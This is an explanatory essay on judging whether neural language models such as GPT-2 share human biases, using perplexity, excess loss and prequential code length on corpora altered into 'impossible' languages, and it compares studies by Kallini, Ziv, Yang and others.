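Someone who knows a language perfectly still cannot predict every next word. The entropy of the language is the average surprisal that remains for a perfect predictor, and no model can have a lower loss on average. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next in some context, and q(x) the model's probability. The expected loss, or cross-entropy, is

cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

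Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits it in two:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term is the entropy. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. Averaging over contexts gives

excess loss = cross-entropy − entropy = Kullback-Leibler divergence

Raw perplexity equals 2^entropy × 2^excess, so a high perplexity can mean that the language is unpredictable, that the model has learned it badly, or both.

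In the example, let the entropy be 3.0 bits per token for A and 3.4 for B. Subtracting these from the losses changes the comparison:

| Block | Excess on A | Excess on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The excess is now lower on B in every block. A perfect model of B would have a perplexity of 10.6, so the actual 11.3 in the last block is close to the best possible. A perfect model of A would have a perplexity of 8, and the actual figure is 9.2.

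Entropy is often hard to determine. Someya and colleagues generated some of their languages from small probabilistic machines, for which they could calculate the entropy exactly. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, and a model's loss gives only an upper limit. But if two languages have the same entropy, the difference in loss equals the difference in excess loss. Someya and colleagues therefore rearranged English sentences in reversible ways, which leave the entropy unchanged. They warn that comparing raw losses without such a control can lead to wrong conclusions.

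### Prequential code length

Excess loss describes one moment in training. To describe the whole course of learning, researchers can add up the losses on each item just before the model learns from it. This sum is the prequential code length, from "predictive" and "sequential":

code length = Σ −log₂ q_{i−1}(x_i)

where x_i is the i-th item and q_{i−1} is the model after training on all the items before it.

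The name "code" comes from a thought experiment about sending data. Alice wants to send Bob a text in as few bits as possible, and both start with the same untrained network and training procedure. Each item takes as many bits to send as its surprisal. After each item, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and Alice never has to send the network's weights.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied prequential coding to the labels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The code took about 4,100 bits, compared with about 199,000 for sending the labels without any learning and more than 8.6 million for sending a trained network's weights in full.

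In the example, the model learned B better than A, even though the total code is shorter for A (17,300 bits) than for B (17,600). A looks easier by this total only because it is the more predictable language. Even someone who knew both languages perfectly would need 12,000 bits for A and 13,600 for B. Subtracting these from the totals leaves an excess of 5,300 bits for A and 4,000 for B.

These totals match the areas calculated earlier. The area under a learning curve equals code length when the curve plots loss in bits against the number of items, and the model predicts each item before training on it, which it does only once. A curve of loss on held-out text gives approximately the same area, because the model has seen neither the held-out text nor the next training item. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, caution that the two areas may diverge when a model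 overfits. The area under a perplexity curve is not a code length.

On a second pass through the data, the model has already seen the items, so its losses no longer measure how well it predicts new ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the losses from the first pass. Blier and Ollivier split the data into blocks. They train a network on everything sent so far, with as many passes as they like, and use it to encode the next block. Repeating passes doesn't invalidate the measurement because Bob already has that text, and the horizontal axis still counts unique items. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes each block larger than the last to keep the number of retrainings small.

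When the entropy is unknown, Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's average loss on held-out text, multiplied by the number of items. If we use the loss in the last block as that average, the example gives 4,500 bits for A and 3,600 for B, the same ranking as before. But this quantity measures how much the model learned, which can differ from how hard the language was to learn. Finzi and colleagues point out that it is small for simple data, where the loss drops at once, and also for random data, where the loss never drops. A language the model fails to learn at all could therefore look as easy as a trivial one.

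*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) subtracts the final model's loss on the training data. This causes a different error if the model has memorised the data, because the loss is then close to zero and almost the entire code counts as excess.

For a Bayesian learner, there is a direct link between excess code and inductive bias. Let w be the prior probability of the true grammar. The learner's probability for a text is a sum over all grammars, so it is at least w times the probability under the true one. Taking negative logarithms gives

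learner's code length ≤ code length under the true grammar + log₂(1/w)

A grammar with a prior of 1 in 1,024 adds at most 10 bits to the learner's code length, however long the text. A transformer has no such explicit prior, but its excess code length can serve as a rough counterpart, measuring the extra bits it needs because it started with the wrong expectations. As Donoway and colleagues note, code length also varies with the training set-up and the order of the examples, so a fair comparison keeps these the same or averages over them.

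Marty and colleagues use the same accounting to predict which of two rules a network will adopt. In their theory, a learner chooses the rule with the lowest total of

bits to describe the rule + N × excess loss per item

where N is the number of items. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and loses half a bit per item, while an accurate rule takes 1,100 bits and loses nothing. The crude rule is cheaper up to 2,000 items and the accurate one after that. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched from an easy but unreliable cue, such as colour, to the shape of the digit at about the predicted amount of data. The correlation between predicted and observed switching points, across all their settings, was 0.976. A preference for one rule over another may therefore hold only for a certain amount of data.

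### What an average conceals

All these measures start from an average over tokens, which can hide whether a model has learned a particular rule. Suppose a language has a special marker at one token in twenty, and a model's loss is two bits higher at each of those tokens because it has not learned where the marker goes. The average loss rises by only 0.1 bits and the perplexity by about 7%. An unrelated difference in how well the model has learned the vocabulary could easily have as large an effect.

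Jia and colleagues take lower perplexity as a sign that a model understands a language better. But perplexity also depends on how confident the model is. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 60%, has an average loss of 0.85 bits. A model that is right 85% of the time, but always gives its answer a probability of 99%, has an average loss of 1.01 bits. The second model is more accurate but has worse perplexity because its loss on each wrong answer is so large.

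Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, compared perplexity with accuracy in a transformer that learned to report whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested each one on new strings. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, checkpoints with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the relationship disappeared, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. They also proved that if a transformer of a common type can confidently copy strings of any length from some sequence, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with a perplexity close to the minimum, because perplexity is based on an average over all the bits and one wrong bit among thousands barely affects it.

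This matters more when researchers want to know how a model treats sentences unlike any in its training than when they test it on the kind of text it trained on, as in most experiments with altered languages. For unfamiliar sentences, they need to score the specific choice they are studying.

### Why people have no comparable curve

Researchers can measure a model's probabilities at any stage of training without changing the model, whereas a volunteer gives one answer at a time and may learn from the question. Researchers can also train identical copies of a network on A and B, but they cannot undo a person's learning of A before teaching them B. Reading times are an indirect measure of people's expectations, since people tend to read surprising words more slowly, and Shani and colleagues report that models' surprisal predicts reading times in several languages. But these times mainly reflect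 the effort of people who already know the language and don't show how they learned it.

Bowers and Mitchell regard the speed at which infants learn as a central challenge for any model of human language. There is no matching record for an infant who grew up with an impossible language, so there is no human learning curve for impossible languages to compare with the one for attested languages. Even among attested languages, Shani and colleagues find no universal ranking from easy to hard. Children reliably learn the language around them, though they master a given construction at different ages in different languages. If a model has a higher perplexity on Russian than on English, there is no known human difference to compare with that gap.

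Rank order is one of the simpler quantities that do allow a comparison. If people with equal exposure learn one pattern best, another less well and a third worst, researchers can check whether a model's excess losses rise in the same order. This requires no common unit, but it does require several patterns, because a random ranking matches the human order one time in six with three patterns and one time in 120 with five.

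Researchers can also use choice rates. People choose between two phrases, and the model assigns a probability to each. If the phrases contain the same words in different orders, much of the unpredictability of the vocabulary cancels out. The model's results still have to be scored in the same way as people's choices. Suppose a model gives one order 51% of the probability and the other 49% on every item. The first order is then the more probable one in 100% of items, but sampling from those probabilities would produce it only 51% of the time. Either figure could appear in a paper as the model's choice rate, but only the second resembles a count of individual human choices.

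The sign of a preference, meaning which of two patterns a learner favours, is easier to compare between learners because it doesn't depend on the preference's strength. But two unrelated learners would agree on a single sign half the time by chance, so agreement is weak evidence of a shared bias unless it holds across many separate preferences.

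## Corpora altered to break the rules of human language

Researchers can train a network on an impossible language, which they cannot do with a child. They start from a corpus, a large collection of real text, and make the same kind of change to every sentence, such as reversing the word order. Then they train a new model on the altered corpus and another, with the same design and settings, on the original. The two corpora have the same content and nearly the same vocabulary, so if one model learns faster, the change to the sentences is the most likely reason.

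The table shows how Kallini and colleagues' main changes alter the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2's tokeniser splits it into nine tokens, including the full stop.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
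| Shuffle within blocks of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every second token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reversal after a marker, R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb marker, S, directly after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
| Verb marker four tokens later | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
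| Verb marker four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

A random shuffle reorders each sentence differently, so the original order cannot be recovered. A fixed shuffle uses the same arrangement for all sentences with the same number of tokens, so a learner could in principle undo it. The reversed corpora have a marker, R, at a random point in each sentence. The comparison corpus has R in the same places but no reversal, so R alone cannot explain a difference between them. In the last three rows, a separate marker replaces the verb's ending, S for a singular verb and P for a plural one. In one of these rows the marker comes directly after the verb, much like the English "-s", while in the other two its position depends on counting.

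### The first experiments, on recurrent networks

Researchers were judging models by what they should fail to learn before today's language models existed. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised a neural network that formed English past tenses, partly because its design would also allow a past tense made by reversing the verb, which no language has. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, turned this criticism into a training experiment. They trained a recurrent network on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, after inserting a marker at a random point in each sentence and altering what followed it in one of three ways.

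In one corpus, the words after a marker were reversed, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog [marker] apples likes barks". In another, a random word was repeated 23 times before the sentence resumed. For the last, the dictionary was shuffled once to give every word an arbitrary partner, and each word after the marker was replaced with its partner, so the same sentence became "The man whose dog [marker] and copy Simpson".

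After the network had made 40 passes through the data, Mitchell and Bowers tested whether it scored the correct form of a verb, singular or plural, higher than the wrong one. For the corpus with repeated words, they made the repeated word the wrong form of the verb, so the network had to choose "barks" after "The dog" and 23 copies of "bark". It was right 79.3% of the time on both ordinary and partly reversed English, 75.6% with the shuffled dictionary, and 73.2% with the repeated words. None of the differences was statistically significant.

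This is good evidence that the network could master agreement in very strange sentences, but weaker evidence that those sentences were no harder than ordinary ones. The averages come from only four or five training runs, and the six-point gap between ordinary English and the repeated words has a standard error of about five points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Mitchell and Bowers also measured accuracy only at the end of training, so a network that needed twice as long to learn the altered language could have finished with the same score.

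Mitchell and Bowers then looked at which of the network's connection weights mattered most for each choice of verb. They scored the overlap between two choices from 0, meaning no overlap, to 1, meaning that the same weights mattered in the same way. An ordinary sentence and its partly reversed version typically scored about 0.7, while two unrelated ordinary sentences scored close to 0. Mitchell and Bowers contrast this with people, who seem to use different brain regions for natural and unnatural rules. But unlike two unrelated sentences, an ordinary sentence and its reversed version share a verb and most of their other words, so some of the overlap may reflect vocabulary more than grammar.

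### GPT-2 on English and its altered versions

Kallini and colleagues followed a transformer through the whole course of learning. They trained separate GPT-2 small models on an original corpus and on each altered version of it. The original contained about 100 million words, largely from transcribed speech, subtitles and books. Each model trained for 3,000 steps, or 10 to 12 passes through the text. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and tracked perplexity on 10,000 unseen sentences.

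The learning curves separated after about 500 steps, and unaltered English kept the lowest perplexity throughout. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by fixed shuffles and then by shuffles within blocks of ten, five and three tokens. Shuffles within the smallest blocks came close to ordinary English. The gap between the reversed versions and their comparison corpus was smaller than the gap for most of the shuffles. For the rules that involve counting, Kallini and colleagues describe the differences as "quite minimal".

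When Jia and colleagues applied the same changes to a smaller corpus, GPT-2's perplexity rose by 84% with random shuffling, 58% with a fixed shuffle and only 1% with full reversal. It rose by 8% when the verb marker came four tokens late and by 33% when it came four words late. The 33% rise is not small, so the size of the penalty for counting seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

Fixed shuffles are hard to learn because the arrangement depends on the sentence's length, which isn't available to a model that reads from left to right until the sentence ends. The models still learned something about their arrangements, since each had lower perplexity on text with the shuffle it was trained on than on text with another.

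Kallini and colleagues think this ranking roughly matches a continuum of impossibility, which runs from random word order at one end to counting rules near the border with real languages. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object that the continuum is arbitrary because no theory explains why one language on it should be more impossible than the next. The objection does not affect the comparisons with English, but it means that the match between the two rankings adds little evidence.

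Since one token barely affects average perplexity, Kallini and colleagues also measured surprisal at the marker. After "He clean", a model that has learned the English-like rule should give S a low surprisal. If S is missing and "his" comes next, the surprisal of "his" should be high. On both measures, the model with the marker directly after the verb did best throughout training. The model that had to count tokens usually did better than the one that had to count words, presumably because GPT-2 processes text as tokens. Still, all three models learned to expect the marker in roughly the right place.

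In another experiment, Kallini and colleagues traced how the models chose the marker. They ran each model on the opening of a sentence with a singular subject, then again with a plural subject. They then copied the network's internal numbers, at one layer and one word, from the plural run into the singular run. If the model now predicted the plural marker, those numbers must have carried the information that the subject was plural. In all three models, this information stayed at the subject until about the third of GPT-2's twelve layers and then moved to the token just before the marker. In the model with the English-like rule, copying the numbers produced the expected marker almost every time by about training step 1,500, earlier than in the other two.

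GPT-2 learned the counting rules more slowly than the natural rule, but handled them in much the same way. Kallini and colleagues call this a natural solution to an unnatural pattern. A critic could cite the same result as evidence that GPT-2 differs from human learners, since Moro and others believe that people process counting rules as puzzles rather than as language.

Changing the learning-rate warm-up did not affect the ranking of the languages, and models without positional encodings gave results that supported the main findings. Kallini and colleagues suspect that the bias behind these results is related to information locality, but they did not isolate that bias. Hunter objects that none of their languages places the marker at a distance determined by constituent structure.

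### Twelve languages and nine

All these experiments used English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families, including Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Their corpora were translations of the same million or so sentences, mostly from film subtitles and TED talks, so every language had the same content. They made nine altered versions of each corpus, using fixed shuffles, shuffles within blocks, even-odd reordering or full reversal. They left out counting rules and partial reversal.

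In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.353). Some of the gaps narrowed later in training and were no longer significant, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese. Yang and colleagues repeated the original English experiments with a tenth of the text and got the same ranking.

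They then tried the harder task of separating all the real languages from all the altered ones by perplexity, and only partly succeeded. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in blocks of three. A simple classifier that labelled each language as real or altered, using the language model's perplexities during training, reached a macro F1 score of 0.75. This score averages how well a classifier identifies each of the two groups, and 1 is perfect. Calling every language altered would score about 0.47, since altered versions outnumber real languages nine to one. The perplexities therefore help to identify the real languages.

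Ziv and colleagues reached a very different conclusion with nine languages, including Finnish, Greek, Hebrew and Russian. They made six altered versions of each. Two reversed all or part of the sentence, one applied a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, one swapped neighbouring words, one exchanged only the first and third words, and one moved a marker from directly after the verb to three words later. This gave 54 pairs of learning curves, and in many pairs the two curves almost coincided. The real language had the lower curve, on average, in only 28 pairs, where an even split would be 27. The p-value of 0.892 means that a result at least this far from an even split would happen by chance about nine times in ten.

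The results differed greatly between alterations. Real text was easier than text with neighbouring words swapped in eight of the nine languages. It was easier than fully reversed text in only two, and easier than text with the first and third words exchanged in only two. The remaining alterations gave the expected result in 16 of 27 pairs.

Ziv and colleagues also reasoned that if a model separates possible from impossible languages, its perplexities should vary less between real languages than between versions of the same language. They found the opposite. Every version of Russian and Italian, altered or not, had a higher perplexity than any version of the other seven languages.

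This comparison is a poor test of whether impossible languages are harder for a model to learn. Suppose one language has a perplexity of 20 and its altered version 24, while another has 60 and its altered version 66. Both real languages are easier than their altered versions, but they differ far more from each other than from those versions. The result does count against the stronger idea that learning curves alone could explain which languages exist. Even that conclusion is tentative, because the Wikipedia articles that Ziv and colleagues used were not translations of one another, and perplexity per word is hard to compare across languages.

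### Why the results conflict

The two multilingual studies had similar results for swaps of neighbouring words or tokens. Yang and colleagues found the real language easier in 11 of 12 cases, and Ziv and colleagues in 8 of 9. The results differ most clearly for full reversal, which was harder than the real language in all 12 cases in Yang and colleagues' study but in only 2 of 9 in Ziv and colleagues'.

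Other results on reversal vary just as much. Kallini and colleagues found a small penalty, and Jia and colleagues found almost none. Wang and Ma report a final loss of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on ordinary text, each from a single run. Bowers and Mitchell cite a 2024 study by Luo, Ramscar and Love in which models did equally well on scientific text written forwards and backwards.

The three main studies of GPT-2 differ in several ways that could matter.

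| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Words and pieces of words | Mostly words and pieces of words | Whole words |
| Text | About 100 million words, mixed sources | About 10 million words, translations | 90 million tokens, Wikipedia |
| Languages | English | 12 | 9 |
| Warm-up | 300 steps | 120 steps | None |
| Training steps | 3,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
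| Runs per version | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |
| Counted marker | Shows singular or plural | Not tested | Same after every verb |

The choice of tokeniser may affect comparisons within a language, though Ziv and colleagues did not expect theirs to. Shuffling tokens can break words apart as well as change their order. GPT-2 can fairly easily predict the token "lf" in "bookshelf" after reading "books" and "he", but a shuffle removes that context. Ziv and colleagues shuffled whole words, so some of the larger gaps in the other two studies may come from broken words rather than broken grammar. This cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the conflict over full reversal, which keeps the pieces of a word together.

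During warm-up, the optimiser gradually increases its step size at the start of training. Without it, large early steps can disrupt learning for a while. Kallini and colleagues got the same ranking with three different lengths of warm-up, but they trained no models without it. Early readings carry the most weight in Ziv and colleagues' average, so one unstable start could determine which language appears easier.

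Repeated runs would reveal such accidents. Ziv and colleagues don't mention repeating any runs, and their total computing time of about 81 hours, at about an hour per experiment, matches one run for each of their 81 corpora. With a single run, chance matters most when the alteration is smallest. Swapping the first and third words leaves most of a long sentence unchanged, so the two curves should be nearly identical, and the random seed may determine which is lower. A count of wins gives that pair as much weight as one in which the whole sentence is scrambled.

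Fixed shuffles, which use a different scrambled order for every sentence length, provide a check on the method because both sides of the dispute expect them to be harder to learn than real text. Of the six alterations, swapping neighbours was harder than real text in the most languages, eight out of nine. Fixed shuffles were therefore harder in at most eight, so in at least one language GPT-2 learned them about as easily as real text, or more easily. This surprising result suggests that noise or the training settings masked some real differences.

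The counting rules also differed. Kallini and colleagues' marker depended on whether the verb was singular or plural, so a model had to carry that information across the gap. Ziv and colleagues used the same marker after every verb, so a model only had to learn where to put it. Near-equal curves are less surprising for this simpler task.

Ziv and colleagues concede that their settings could have changed the results, but argue that if learning curves are supposed to explain which languages are possible, the explanation shouldn't depend on such choices. That is fair, but a finding of no difference shouldn't depend on them either. Running both sets of alterations with both tokenisers, with and without warm-up and with several seeds, would show which choice matters.

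### What success on an impossible language would prove

Researchers on both sides accept that these models can learn some very strange rules, but they disagree about what this implies. The main exchange took place in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes major articles together with critical commentaries and a reply.

The main article, Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), discusses an objection that compares neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to model the planets' motion around a stationary Earth. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can fit any path, so a good fit is no evidence about how planets really move. If networks could learn any language equally well, their success with English would be just as uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald cite the experiments with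 altered corpora as evidence that networks have biases that align with human language.

Bowers and Mitchell respond that only two of the alterations in Kallini and colleagues' study caused real difficulty: random shuffles, which have no word order to learn, and fixed shuffles, which amount to a separate random language for each sentence length. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this is a mischaracterisation, because all the altered versions were harder to learn than English.

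Both descriptions fit the curves. English had the lowest perplexity, but its lead over the reversed and counting versions was small. The disagreement is about whether a small but consistent lead counts as human-like difficulty with the altered languages, which nobody can settle without human learning curves for those languages.

Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learning method that does well on one type of data must do badly on others. They conclude that a model's failures are to be expected and prove nothing, whereas its success with an impossible language falsifies it as a model of human learning. But the theorems only guarantee that a network will do badly on some data, not that it will do worse on altered English than on English itself. It could do badly on other data instead, so it is informative to find out which data it learns badly.

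Bowers and Mitchell have a stronger case for setting aside random and needlessly complex text. The most useful test would use an altered language that is as simple and predictable as the original but that people could not learn.

Their claim of falsification also depends on people being unable to learn the language in question, which is far from certain for fully reversed English. Reversal keeps every constituent together in mirror image, so verbs follow their objects and prepositions become postpositions, as in Japanese. Kallini and colleagues say that reversed English may seem plausible as grammar, and that reversal mainly disrupts other things, such as how pronouns refer back to earlier words. A model that learns reversed text well is therefore not clearly different from a person.

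Counting rules and partial reversal are better candidates, but the human evidence on them is mixed. The German volunteers mastered their counting rules, though Mitchell and Bowers noted in 2020 that the volunteers responded faster to the real rules. Neither result shows how a child would respond.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* that the human mind builds hierarchical structures, while language models analyse flat strings of words. They say that randomly shuffled English is not a language, and that the remaining differences between English and its altered versions are either minimal or due to computational complexity. They add that children cannot acquire rules based on linear order, whereas models readily detect them, so studying models can reveal nothing about how children learn.

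The crucial claim, about children, rests mainly on the absence of such rules from the world's languages and on brain imaging of adults. Even if it is true, the conclusion is too strong, because a model that learns counting rules too easily lacks at least one human bias but may share others. A difference that is due to complexity may also reflect a shared bias, since the experiments on harmonic order suggest that people prefer simple grammars too.

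Futrell and Mahowald claim only a partial overlap, so one impossible language that a model learns easily would not refute them. It would still be a problem for anyone who presents a language model as a complete theory of how people acquire language, and many such languages would weaken even Futrell and Mahowald's claim.

Kallini and Potts propose using the models as instruments. Researchers would train them on pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and then redesign the models to better distinguish the languages in each pair. For example, reducing a transformer's memory for its context might strengthen its preference for information locality and make it more like people. Under this approach, differences between models and people are as valuable as similarities, and Ziv and colleagues' results are part of the evidence.

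No result seems to count against this proposal, which is a weakness. If agreement and disagreement are both informative, its supporters need to say in advance what would make them give up on the models. One reasonable standard would be to give up on a model if its difficulties predicted human difficulties no better than a simple measure of complexity did, since the model would then add nothing to that measure.

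Kallini and Potts suggest that, as confidence in the models grows, researchers might use them as evidence about whether a disputed language is possible. This reasoning could be circular. If engineers have adjusted a model until it separates the languages already labelled possible from those labelled impossible, its success with those languages does not independently support the labels. Researchers would have to hold back some clear cases and check whether the adjusted model separates them correctly.

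## Separating the learner's bias from the difficulty of the language

A model may do worse on altered English because of its own biases, or because the alteration has made the text harder for any learner to predict. Bowers and Mitchell favour the second explanation, arguing that the impossible languages models struggle with are "simply more complex (or random)" than English. Randomness and complexity affect a learner differently, and information theory can distinguish them.

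### Reversible reorderings

Consider a language with three sentences. "Dogs bark" makes up half of all text, "dogs sleep" a quarter and "cats sleep" a quarter. The table shows the surprisal, in bits, for someone who knows these probabilities and reads each sentence forwards or backwards.

| Sentence | Forwards | Backwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs bark | dogs 0.4, bark 0.6 | bark 1, dogs 0 | 1 |
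| dogs sleep | dogs 0.4, sleep 1.6 | sleep 1, dogs 1 | 2 |
| cats sleep | cats 2, sleep 0 | sleep 1, cats 1 | 2 |

Reversal moves surprisal from one word to another but leaves each total unchanged. The same holds for any reversible alteration, meaning one that never turns two different sentences into the same one. Each altered sentence then has exactly the probability of its original, so the sum that defines entropy has the same terms:

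entropy of altered language = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s) = entropy of original language

where s ranges over the original sentences. If the alteration also keeps the number of tokens the same, the entropy per token doesn't change either. A learner that mastered both languages would end with the same loss on each. Any gap that remains at the end of training must come from the learner, including its optimiser and the amount of text it has read.

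Fixed shuffles are reversible, so randomness cannot explain why models learn them poorly. Complexity might, since a learner has to discover a separate arrangement for every sentence length. Specifying an arrangement of n tokens takes log₂(n!) bits, which adds up to about 4,600 bits for all lengths up to 50. In principle, a learner has to acquire this information only once, but the 58% rise in GPT-2's perplexity that Jia and colleagues measured is an extra 0.66 bits on every token. At that rate, the extra loss exceeds 4,600 bits after about 7,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the training text. GPT-2 therefore does badly mainly because it fails to learn the rule, not because the rule takes so many bits to specify.

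Bowers and Mitchell could accept this and still deny that the gap is evidence about human language, because almost any practical learner would have trouble finding fifty unrelated arrangements. Entropy can be used to show that a gap comes from the learner, but not that the learner's bias resembles a human one.

### Random shuffles

A random shuffle adds entropy of its own:

added entropy = log₂(n!) − remaining uncertainty

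Here n is the number of words. The remaining uncertainty is how unsure a perfect reader of the shuffled sentence would still be about the original sentence and the shuffle applied. If five different words make sense in only one order, nothing remains uncertain, and the shuffle adds log₂(120), or 6.9 bits. No learner can avoid this loss, because nothing in the earlier text helps to predict which order comes next. It amounts to 1.4 bits per word, which multiplies the perplexity by 2.6.

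The increase is smaller when a word repeats or several orders make sense. If "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" are equally common, you can't tell from the shuffled words which one the speaker meant. That leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the shuffle adds 1.6 bits instead of 2.6.

Shuffling can add more entropy per word to longer sentences, up to 2.2 bits for ten words and 3.1 for twenty, so the same model would show a larger gap between shuffled and ordinary English on books than on conversation. Randomly shuffled English had the highest perplexity in the experiments of Kallini and colleagues, but without an estimate of the added entropy, we can learn little about GPT-2 from that result.

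Random markers also add entropy. A marker inserted at random among nine tokens has ten possible positions, so it adds at most 3.3 bits. The added entropy cancels out in Kallini and colleagues' experiment because their comparison corpus has the same markers.

Equal entropy applies to whole sentences, not to single words. For example, Kallini and colleagues mark a singular verb with S. In "The sheep eat S its hay every day", a reader who reaches the marker cannot yet know whether there is one sheep or several. In "The sheep eat its hay every day S", the word "its" has already shown that there is only one. On average, a perfect learner would find the later marker at least as easy to predict, because it has read more of the sentence. GPT-2 nevertheless predicted the marker better when it came directly after the verb, so this result can't be due to the later marker being less predictable.

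### Forwards, backwards and scrambled

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct test of equal entropy in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*. They proved that a model that has learned the true probabilities has the same perplexity for any fixed order of the tokens. They then trained 27 GPT-2 models, in three sizes, on 1.3 billion tokens from twenty years of neuroscience papers. At each size, they trained three models on the text forwards, three on the text backwards and three on the text in a fixed scrambled order that covered the whole context window.

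Forward and backward models had very similar perplexities, with a correlation above 0.99 across passages. Forward models did slightly better, and their lead grew with size, from 0.2 standard deviations in the smallest models to 0.7 in the largest. The scrambled models did worse by more than two standard deviations at every size. Since all the models received the same text, these differences must come from how the models learn.

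Luo and colleagues trace the difference partly to attention. Before training, the models spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. After training, the models trained on forward or backward text attended most to the nearest and most distant tokens, while attention in those trained on scrambled text was more diffuse, especially in the early and middle layers. The preference for nearby tokens therefore depends on the training text as well as the model's design.

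They also criticise earlier experiments, including that of Kallini and colleagues, for leaving out a symbol that marks the start of the text. Without it, a model has nothing from which to predict the first token, so that token doesn't count towards the loss. A forward model's loss therefore leaves out an opening word such as "He", while a backward model's leaves out only the full stop, which is easy to predict because most reversed sentences begin with one. Reversed English would then look harder even for a perfect learner, and the effect would be largest in short sentences. If this affected Kallini and colleagues' results, it probably exaggerated a penalty for reversal that was already small.

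### How tokenisation distorts the comparison

The entropy argument assumes that the two corpora consist of the same tokens. Kallini and colleagues ensured this by splitting sentences into tokens before altering them, but this broke some words apart. Rearranging whole words before splitting them into tokens keeps each word's pieces together but can change the tokens. GPT-2's tokeniser treats "He" at the start of a text and "He" after a space as different tokens, and it may split a longer word differently in the two positions.

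Training a new tokeniser on the altered text makes the comparison even less reliable, because the two models may then predict different units. Luo and colleagues list this as an error in their own 2024 study of reversed text. A simple solution would be to tokenise the original text first and then move all the tokens of a word together.

Unequal token counts can also create a gap. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens and a total surprisal of 40 bits, which gives a perplexity of 16. Adding a marker that the model can predict with certainty leaves the total at 40 bits but spreads it over eleven tokens, so the perplexity falls to 12.4. The altered language looks easier even though the model predicts the original words no better. Ziv and colleagues therefore added matching markers to their unaltered corpora, so that every sentence had as many tokens as its altered counterpart.

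The corpora must also contain the same sentences. Kallini and colleagues had to drop sentences in which the verb was too close to the end for a marker to come four places later. They dropped the same sentences from the comparison corpus, so comparisons among the marker languages are fair. But this left the marker languages with 8.43 million training sentences, compared with 9.69 million for the shuffled and reversed languages, so results for a counting rule and a shuffle are not strictly comparable.

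The type of vocabulary affects what a model has to learn. Ziv and colleagues gave each language a vocabulary of 50,257 whole words, which they concede may put languages like Finnish at a disadvantage. A Finnish noun has many forms, so the list is likely to miss more of the rare ones. Comparing a language with its altered version is safer, since reversibly reordering whole words still leaves entropy unchanged.

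Tokenisation can distort comparisons between real languages. Shani and colleagues describe a 2018 study of 21 languages in which models did worse on languages with richer systems of word forms. Later studies that controlled for tokenisation, or for how much usable text each model received, found a much weaker relationship, so much of the apparent difficulty of these languages came from how researchers had prepared the text.

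### Hunter's objection: counting or distance?

Two languages with the same entropy and the same tokens may still differ in more than the property under study. Hunter makes this criticism of Kallini and colleagues' best-known comparison, between a language that puts the verb marker four words after the verb and one that puts it directly after the verb. Kallini and colleagues concluded from this comparison that GPT-2 is biased against counting.

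Hunter points out that the first language differs from the second both in having a rule that involves counting and in separating the marker from the verb. A learner that handled counting rules and constituent rules equally well might still do worse on the first language just because of the distance between the marker and the verb.

Linguists find it striking that languages link distant words by constituents and never by counting. For example, the verb agrees with "sister" in both "the sister of the kings sings" and "the kings' sister sings", although "sister" is the second word in one and the third in the other. Both of Kallini and colleagues' languages keep this kind of agreement. The counting language has as many constituent rules as the other, plus one counting rule with no counterpart.

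Hunter proposes two fairer comparisons. The first keeps the counting language but pairs it with one where the marker comes at the end of the verb's object, however long the object is. The second keeps the language with the marker directly after the verb but pairs it with one where the marker comes four words after the position where an auxiliary like "will" would stand, which is usually the end of the subject. The sentences below illustrate both.

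| Pair | Counting rule | Constituent rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | She feed it twice a day S | She feed it S twice a day |
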